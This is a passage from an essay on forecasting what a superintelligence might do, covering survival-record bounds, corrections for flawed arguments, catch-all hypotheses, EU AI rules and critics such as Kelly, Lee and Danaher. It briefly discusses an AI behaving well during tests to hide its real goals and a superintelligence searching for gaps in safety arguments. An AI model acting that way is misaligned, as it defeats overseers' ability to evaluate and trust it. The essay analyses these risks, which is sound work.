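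This method handles unknown unknowns unusually well because it sets an upper limit on a whole group of hazards without listing them. However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limit covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If just 0.1 percent of nuclear wars caused extinction, his lower figure would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, likewise warns that further technological breakthroughs may add new dangers.

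The formula also shows that a short record rules out little. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the standard of the table's middle column, this excludes only a constant extinction risk above about 2.8 percent a year. Ten years of living safely alongside a superintelligence would exclude an annual risk above about 21 percent, but only if its capabilities stayed the same. Before a superintelligence exists, *t* is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 for every rate, so the record provides no evidence for one rate over another.

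Our ancestors' long survival is also a poor guide to capabilities that would not threaten anyone, such as engineering an alga to grow ten times faster.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A scientist may calculate that an event has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, but the calculation could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

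P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) · P(not *A*).

The scientist's calculation supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁶, the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the event would have a 10 percent chance if it were. The overall probability is then

10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or a thousand times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

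Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error caused the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In a 1954 nuclear test, the designers understood the relevant theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted.

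Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which left out heat from radioactivity, then unknown. Later work suggests that he went wrong mainly by ignoring the slow movement of hot rock inside the Earth, a possibility that the engineer John Perry raised in 1895. Kelvin may therefore have needed a better model more than a new theory. Still, the example shows how the formula can allow for an unknown unknown, because someone who had never heard of radioactivity could have given Kelvin's argument some chance of being wrong.

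Such flaws are common enough to matter. One analysis estimated that if all journals examined papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though most came from rounding or copying.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, estimated that the risk of it creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis after the collider had been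 running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who had helped assess its safety spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper suggests that the assessment itself might have a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. This bound is valid but very loose, because it treats disaster as certain if the assessment is wrong.

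The result depends heavily on P(*X*|not *A*), the probability of the event if the argument fails. The table keeps the original estimate at 10⁻⁶ and the chance of a flaw at 1 percent.

| Chance of the event if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.000011 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 |

Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what this number should be. They suggest reducing its importance by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two such arguments each had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

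They also answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is weaker for an intelligent agent, because a superintelligence might search for a gap in a safety argument, while a dropped pencil could cause harm through one only by chance. P(*X*|not *A*) should therefore usually be higher if the agent wants *X* than if *X* could happen only by accident.

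In forecasting, the formula is most useful against claims that something is impossible. Suppose a biologist argues that no agent could design a cell that doubles every minute. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and such a cell has a 10 percent chance of being possible if it is, then the probability that the cell is possible is about one in a thousand. The formula can account for unknown reasons why a named event might happen, but it can't be used to assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of.

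Allowing for error also makes little difference when the original estimate is not small. If an argument gives a 10 percent chance of disaster, the same allowance leaves it at 10 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", in answer to the complaint that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning anything. It also argues that people often have to rely on rough, contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

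### Leaving room for what is missing

A forecaster can reserve some probability for everything that is not on the list, instead of correcting one estimate at a time. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony called this remainder the catch-all hypothesis. For example, a biologist studying the unexplained transporter in the minimal cell might estimate a 50 percent chance that it imports sugar, a 30 percent chance that it imports building blocks for DNA and RNA, and a 20 percent chance of something else.

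The difficulty begins when new evidence arrives. Suppose an experiment produces a result that had an 80 percent chance if the protein imports sugar and a 20 percent chance if it imports building blocks. To update the catch-all, the biologist also needs to know how likely the result was if the answer is "something else". Call that probability *x*. By Bayes' rule, the new probability for sugar is

0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2*x*).

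This comes to 87 percent if *x* is 0, but only 61 percent if *x* is 1. The biologist has no good way to choose *x*, because an unspecified explanation makes no definite predictions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the problem by comparing only the named hypotheses. The experiment raises the odds of sugar against building blocks from 5:3 to 20:3, whatever *x* is. That helps the biologist choose between the two, but both could still be wrong.

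### How large the remainder should be

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to assign the catch-all a substantial share of the probability. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence about as well as the theories they accepted. Later scientists adopted some of those alternatives. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and his main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity.

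Charles Darwin thought that the parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the offspring. He assumed that a parent's body directly caused the child's to resemble it. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider that both bodies might instead have a common cause in material passed down the generations. August Weismann considered this, but thought cells became specialised because each kind received only part of the hereditary material. He overlooked the possibility that nearly all cells keep the full set and use different parts of it.

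These biologists were very capable and were studying one of the main questions in their field, which makes Stanford's argument persuasive for poorly understood parts of biology. Critics reply that modern science may miss fewer alternatives because it has many more researchers and better instruments. Stanford's cases also can't show how often scientists miss alternatives, since he picked theories that scientists later replaced. Even a reliable rate would not show how often new options appear, because a new theory can explain how an old treatment works without suggesting a better one.

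### Revising a list after a surprise

Philosophers and economists use the term awareness growth for what happens when someone comes to consider a possibility they had not thought of before. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover this case, because it redistributes probability only among possibilities that were already present. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If *E* and *F* are two of the old possibilities, their probabilities should keep the same ratio:

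P_new(*E*)/P_new(*F*) = P_old(*E*)/P_old(*F*).

Suppose the biologist had considered only sugar and building blocks, and had given them probabilities of 60 percent and 40 percent. Then a colleague suggests that the protein might import a vitamin, and the biologist gives this 20 percent. Under the rule, the other two fall to 48 percent and 32 percent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule does not determine the 20 percent, which the biologist has to choose some other way.

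Keeping the ratio makes sense here because the vitamin idea gives no reason to favour either sugar or building blocks over the other. But the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson have described cases in which a new possibility changes the ratio between the old ones. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you they would be working late. You conclude that the two are probably having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that the two may be planning a surprise party for you.

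You might have started with an 80 percent probability that they were having an affair and 20 percent that they were just good friends. After hearing about the party, you might reverse those figures because you now have an innocent explanation for what you saw, even though you have seen nothing new. The odds of an affair against friendship then fall from 4:1 to 1:4, although the rule requires them to stay the same.

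A defender of the rule could limit it to completely described possibilities, such as "just good friends, with no party". The ratio of that possibility's probability to the probability of an affair may then stay the same, while the party counts as a new possibility. This saves the rule but makes it less useful, because people rarely describe possibilities in enough detail to know which ratios to preserve.

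Forecasts about superintelligence are likely to run into the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster thinks a faster-growing cell is three times as likely to come from rearranging known genes as from adding new chemistry. If a colleague then thinks of a cheap way to test new chemistry, the forecaster should probably raise the odds of the second route. In a poorly understood domain, a new idea will often change how promising the old ones look. A forecaster who reserves 20 percent for unknown possibilities may therefore still have to change how the other 80 percent is divided.

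### Looking beyond a list in practice

Rules can require AI developers to look for dangers beyond the familiar ones, though they cannot set out tests for dangers that nobody has imagined. The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as a process in which developers repeatedly identify, assess and reduce risks until every identified risk is acceptable.

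The chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also compile their own list of other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring models in use. The chapter's long list of potentially dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk is explicitly non-exhaustive.

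Developers must also include "open-ended testing" in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This could reveal abilities that no benchmark measures. But the requirement comes under the analysis of risks the developer has already identified, so a company could comply by looking only for surprises related to those risks. Monitoring after release may catch others, though by then people are already using the model.

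When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to add a safety margin for errors in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. This resembles Ord and colleagues' allowance for a flawed argument, but the chapter does not prescribe a formula or size for the margin.

Testers could also use the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether to continue an open-ended test. If 8 of the 100 unexpected behaviours they recorded were of kinds they had seen only once, the chance that the next unexpected behaviour would be of a new kind would be roughly 8 percent. They would have to restart the count for a more capable model, and it would include only behaviours they had noticed and recognised as unexpected.

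## Objections to arguing from what cannot be imagined

When asked how a superintelligence could do something to a cell or a brain, people often answer that it would find a way nobody can think of. Critics object that one could defend almost any claim this way.

### The demand for details

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) recalls an AI investor complaining that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Nielsen gives three reasons why this demand is hard to meet. A detailed description of a dangerous method might help someone use it. A convincing warning might lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. And anyone who can describe a method in full has found it without superhuman intelligence, so the description cannot show what superhuman intelligence would add.

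The first two reasons apply only to disasters, but the third applies equally to cures. The third reason holds only in advance; grandmasters, for example, could follow AlphaZero's queen sacrifice once they had seen it. Nielsen adds that the same obstacles make it hard to argue convincingly that there is no danger.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) described the resulting deadlock a year later. Sceptics say the scenarios sound like poor science fiction and ask for something more detailed and plausible. The other side answers that people should expect to miss what a superintelligence would do, because it would see possibilities that they do not. Someone who offers a detailed scenario has to defend every detail.

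Yudkowsky and Soares spend a third of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a story about an AI called Sable. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the plot because it was plausible and easy to write, and set it close to the present because a later setting would have needed more invented technology. They expect the real future to be much stranger. A writer in 1925 describing social media or widespread obesity would have had to explain so much that readers would have found the story absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would have been more convincing than one.

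### What added detail does to a probability

The probability that two things are both true is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B*|*A*),

which can never be greater than P(*A*). This is the conjunction rule. If a story has ten details, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 35 percent chance of being right. With 20 such details, the chance is 12 percent.

People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland *and* the two countries to suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its question described a special case of the first, which cannot be more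 likely. Adding detail to a story about a superintelligence can likewise make it more believable but less probable.

A general claim can be likely even when each specific way it could come true is very unlikely. Suppose a superintelligence might speed up a cell's growth in any of 1,000 ways, and each has a 0.05 percent chance of being the one that it uses. The chance that it succeeds is then 50 percent, and ruling out one of the ways would lower that figure by at most 0.05 percentage points.

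However, the rule doesn't show that the general claim is likely. If each of the 1,000 routes had a 0.0001 percent chance, the total would be 0.1 percent. The routes may also share a weak point, as all versions of Freitas's artificial blood cell would if the body reacted badly to hard particles. A hundred stories by the same two writers could easily share one too, such as the assumption that a superintelligence could learn what it needed from a few quick experiments. Critics are right to attack a shared assumption like this, because it remains when the rest of the plot changes.

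### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe Yudkowsky and Soares's method as "more theology than science". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that already exists, but they want a falsifiable prediction about earlier systems and find none. They mainly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what AI systems will want, but a similar objection applies to claims about capabilities. A believer can treat an AI system's discovery of a surprising method as confirmation, and can explain a failure to find one by saying that the system was not yet intelligent enough.

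The argument about unknown unknowns predicts surprises in rich domains and none in closed ones, because premise 2 ties surprises to how poorly people understand a domain. Discovering a way to force a win at tic-tac-toe would refute it. So would a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, which is on Nielsen's list of things that no superintelligence could produce. But hardly anyone expects either to happen, so their absence is only weak evidence for the argument.

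Results from richer domains are more informative. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) lists AI systems that helped write new mathematical proofs in 2025 and Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown software flaws. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the second example. In both cases machines found things that specialists had missed, but they were working on kinds of problems that specialists already understood. Mathematicians know the rules of proof, and security researchers already look for software flaws.

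A better test would compare domains that experts had ranked by how well people understand them. The experts would rank the domains before the test, so that no one could call a domain rich because it had produced a surprise. For each domain, they would list every approach they could think of to a set goal, such as making a paperclip more cheaply or making a cell grow faster. An AI system would then search for solutions, and judges who did not know the ranking would count the working ones that were not on the lists.

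If 2 of 50 working solutions were missing from the list for paperclips and 15 of 50 from the list for cells, that would support premise 2. It would seriously weaken the argument if the two numbers were about equal, or if stronger AI systems found no more unlisted solutions than weaker ones did. Results from existing systems might not hold for a superintelligence, but the test would show that evidence could count against the argument.

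### Intelligence as magic

Technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, from The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing scientific literature, because resolving its contradictions takes more experiments.

Kelly expects simulations to help researchers choose promising experiments. But he points out that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that researchers then have to check it against reality. The missing details may not matter, however. Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be in a century from little more than their masses and motions. Biologists don't yet know which details of a cell they could leave out.

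Nielsen is more exact about when experiments are needed. He imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power who has never observed a human body. This person might deduce that DNA was possible, but not that people are made with it, because that depends on how life happened to evolve. But when an accurate theory already includes the relevant facts, thinking can reveal something entirely new. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, even if others can see everything they send. Cryptographers had long assumed this was impossible, and they needed no experiment to discover otherwise.

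Public-key cryptography is a good example of an unknown unknown that people found by thought alone, but it comes from mathematics. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to discover many phenomena hidden in existing theories, though he admits he cannot be sure. Physicists have known the basic equation for the particles in water since the 1920s, but as far as he knows, they still cannot derive from it the equations that describe how water flows. Deriving the behaviour of a cell is presumably much harder.

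In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee sees a contradiction in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They write that nobody could predict the details of what evolution will produce, "no matter how clever you are", but they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". Lee thinks living things may be too complex for anyone to understand or control fully. The two claims are compatible, since predicting that evolution will produce a peacock is a different task from studying a peacock that already exists. Lee also argues that even very clever people need slow and error-prone experiments, and this objection is harder to answer.

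*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. It uses "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Normal technologies can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. The Substack post *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, says the main disagreement is about the step from capability to power, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not take for granted. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build power into intelligence by defining it as the ability to predict *and* steer the world.

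The distinction between discoveries and options matters for forecasts in biology. A system might design a better cell without having a laboratory, money or permission to make one. The design would be a discovery, but making the cell would not yet be an option. However, normal technologies have also led to things that nobody had listed as possibilities. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays while passing electricity through a glass tube, nearly a century after the first battery. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the inference that if AI's effects are gradual, AI must be continuous with past technologies. A technology can indeed spread slowly and still produce surprises, though the slow spread would mainly give people more time to react to them.

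Kelly agrees with part of the argument about unknown unknowns. He doubts that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, since a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns and a person cannot. But he expects AI systems to think in ways not found in nature and to ask questions no human would. If he is right, AI could find options that people had missed, even if it were not superhuman in every respect.

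Someone defending the argument can therefore reply that it requires only some usable options that physics allows and people have missed. The reply is sound, but it defends a modest claim, which one minor improvement to a cell would satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares claim more. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a superintelligence's exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that they would come close to the limits of physics. The modest claim can't settle whether they are right, or the separate question of whether intelligence itself can go far beyond the human level. Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, said in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how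 to find out.

### Cures and defences that nobody has listed

If unknown options exist, some of them must be helpful. Nielsen grew up worrying about overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and later noticed that many of the worst predictions had not come true. He thinks pessimists easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to end in disaster, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production largely removed the danger. Few people foresaw how such problems would be solved.

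People could also use AI to defend themselves. Lee points out that a person playing chess against an AI program can run a copy of the same program, follow its advice and expect to win about half the time. He therefore asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

The Elo formula for chess shows how much depends on that gap. If the best program leads the second-best by 100 points, its expected score is 0.64, so a player advised by the second-best can keep the contest fairly close. If it leads by 400 points, its expected score is 0.91. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. He also assumes that people could make copies of the AI that would help them. This defence would be much weaker if one system gained a long lead or if the copies shared its goals.

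Even two equally intelligent sides may not benefit equally, because a defender has to find nearly every weakness to stop an attacker who needs only one. Suppose a program contains 100 security flaws, and its owner's AI finds and repairs each one with a probability of 95 percent. If an attacker's AI finds each remaining flaw with a probability of 50 percent, and all these chances are independent, the attacker has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

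But this arithmetic does not give harmful uses a general advantage. The chances may not be independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, which helps the defender. A program's owner can also start searching for flaws before releasing it. In medicine, the helpful side often needs only one success, since a single good drug may be enough to treat a disease, which cannot plan a response as an attacker can.

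The order of discovery can matter too. Nielsen observes that the kind of threat long-range missiles pose depends on whether an effective shield comes before or after them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accordingly argues that the West must not slow its work on defence while its adversaries speed up their work on attack. Nielsen's larger worry is that some dangers might have no practical defence. As a natural precedent, he cites microbes that began to release oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. The oxygen probably poisoned many other forms of life, which had never been exposed to so much of it. This happened over a very long time, and no one was trying to prevent it, so it is weak evidence about how a society with AI would cope.

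Nielsen also doubts that researchers could make the helpful discoveries without also making the harmful ones. Quantum mechanics and relativity contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on those weapons, wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), Nielsen argues that the basic danger is how much power a superintelligence would give to anyone, including people who fully control it.

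Neither side has measured the balance. Optimists cite problems that people have solved, such as unsafe cars and aircraft, while Nielsen replies that the world only just avoided a large nuclear war. He acknowledges that he expects very dangerous discoveries partly because of intuition. In his experience, physicists and chemists tend to have a feeling for how much about matter remains undiscovered, while economists do not. Economists may have better intuitions about scarcity and how people respond to threats.

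The symmetry objection therefore counts against inferring directly that there will be a disaster because there are options we have not thought of. It does not weaken the claim that such options exist, since an unforeseen cure is as much an unknown unknown as an unforeseen danger.

### A claim that could justify anything

The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher compares some arguments about AI with a position in the philosophy of religion called sceptical theism. Critics of religion argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, such as that of a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that the suffering may serve some greater good that humans cannot perceive. But the same reply could apply to any suffering, so someone who finds an injured child could no longer be sure that helping would be for the best.

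Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, sees the same pattern in Bostrom's warning that an AI system might behave well during tests to hide its real goals. If good behaviour is never reassuring, a dangerous system might already exist and be pretending to be harmless. Danaher thinks it follows that either the argument is flawed or people should stop all AI research. He complains of an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning treating a scenario as very important in practice merely because it is possible.

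He criticizes an argument about motives, but an argument about capabilities can go wrong in the same way. Whenever a biologist sees no way to do something, a believer can answer that the biologist would see none even if a superintelligence could do it. However, the divine purposes that sceptical theists appeal to may stay hidden forever, while people sometimes discover hidden options in nature, as they did with X-rays. They can therefore learn something about how often they overlook such options.

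The problem becomes worse when the imagined stakes have no upper limit. Suppose one plan is certain to produce a benefit of 999 units, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing 1,000 trillion. The second plan has the higher expected value, at 1,000 units. If someone improves the first plan, supporters of the second can imagine a larger benefit. A third person can imagine an equally enormous harm from the second plan, and the result of the calculation will depend on which unknown is assumed to be bigger.

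A catch-all of stated size removes much of this freedom. Suppose the best method that biologists have listed would speed up a cell's growth by 10 units. A forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a superintelligence would end up using it, and reserves 20 percent for methods missing from the list. If known chemistry limits any method to 50 units, the expected gain is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × *g*,

where *g* lies between 0 and 50. The result is between 8 and 18 units, so a plan that reliably gained 20 would be better whatever the unknown methods turned out to be. The forecaster still has to defend the 20 percent and the limit of 50, and critics can challenge either number.

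Danaher and Kelly both accept that the size of the probability matters. Danaher says that a vanishingly small chance of human extinction would not by itself deserve serious attention, but that a chance of 5 or 10 percent might. Kelly compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, since both have a probability above zero. He supports some work on preventing asteroid strikes but would not let the possibility govern city planning. His comparison relies on his view that superhuman AI is very unlikely, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks it probable.

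Physicists at Los Alamos faced potentially unlimited harm in 1945, when they had to consider whether the first test of an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but the physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety against this reaction sustaining itself. Ceglowski attributes their confidence to the laws of nuclear reactions, which were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for changes to a brain, so a forecaster has to rely on a much rougher estimate of what a list of known possibilities leaves out.

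### What a careful version has to state

Most of these objections are weaker if the person making the argument specifies the domain, what people do not know about it, how the agent would learn what it needs, and how probable the claim is. None of this requires describing the unknown option itself. The table gives two examples, with purely illustrative probabilities.

| | The minimal cell | Chronic pain |
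|---|---|---|
| Domain | Growth in laboratory broth | How the human brain processes pain |
| What people do not know | What about 40 genes do, and how the genes interact | How the neurons connect, and how the brain's current state changes its responses |
| How the agent would learn | Thousands of tests at once, each taking a week | Brain recordings and patient trials, each with a year of follow-up |
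| Claim | Within five years, a superintelligence makes the cell double every 30 minutes, using a method missing from biologists' list | Within five years, a superintelligence gives most patients relief that lasts a year, using a method missing from doctors' list |
| Probability | 30% | 5% |

The first claim gets a higher probability mainly because the agent could learn faster. Five years allow about 260 consecutive rounds of week-long tests, but at most five of year-long trials. Fast growth is also known to be possible in bacteria, since the common bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes. A critic who thinks 30 percent is too high can now give reasons, such as how slowly the minimal cell makes proteins. Forecasters could also test a smaller version of the claim with current AI systems by setting an easier target and writing the list of methods first.

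Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about DNA meets only part of this standard. They name a domain and a deadline of one week, and they call it a wild guess. But a week leaves little time to learn by experiment, since growing one minimal cell into a billion would take more than half of it. They therefore come close to claiming that existing data already contains nearly everything a superintelligence would need to know.
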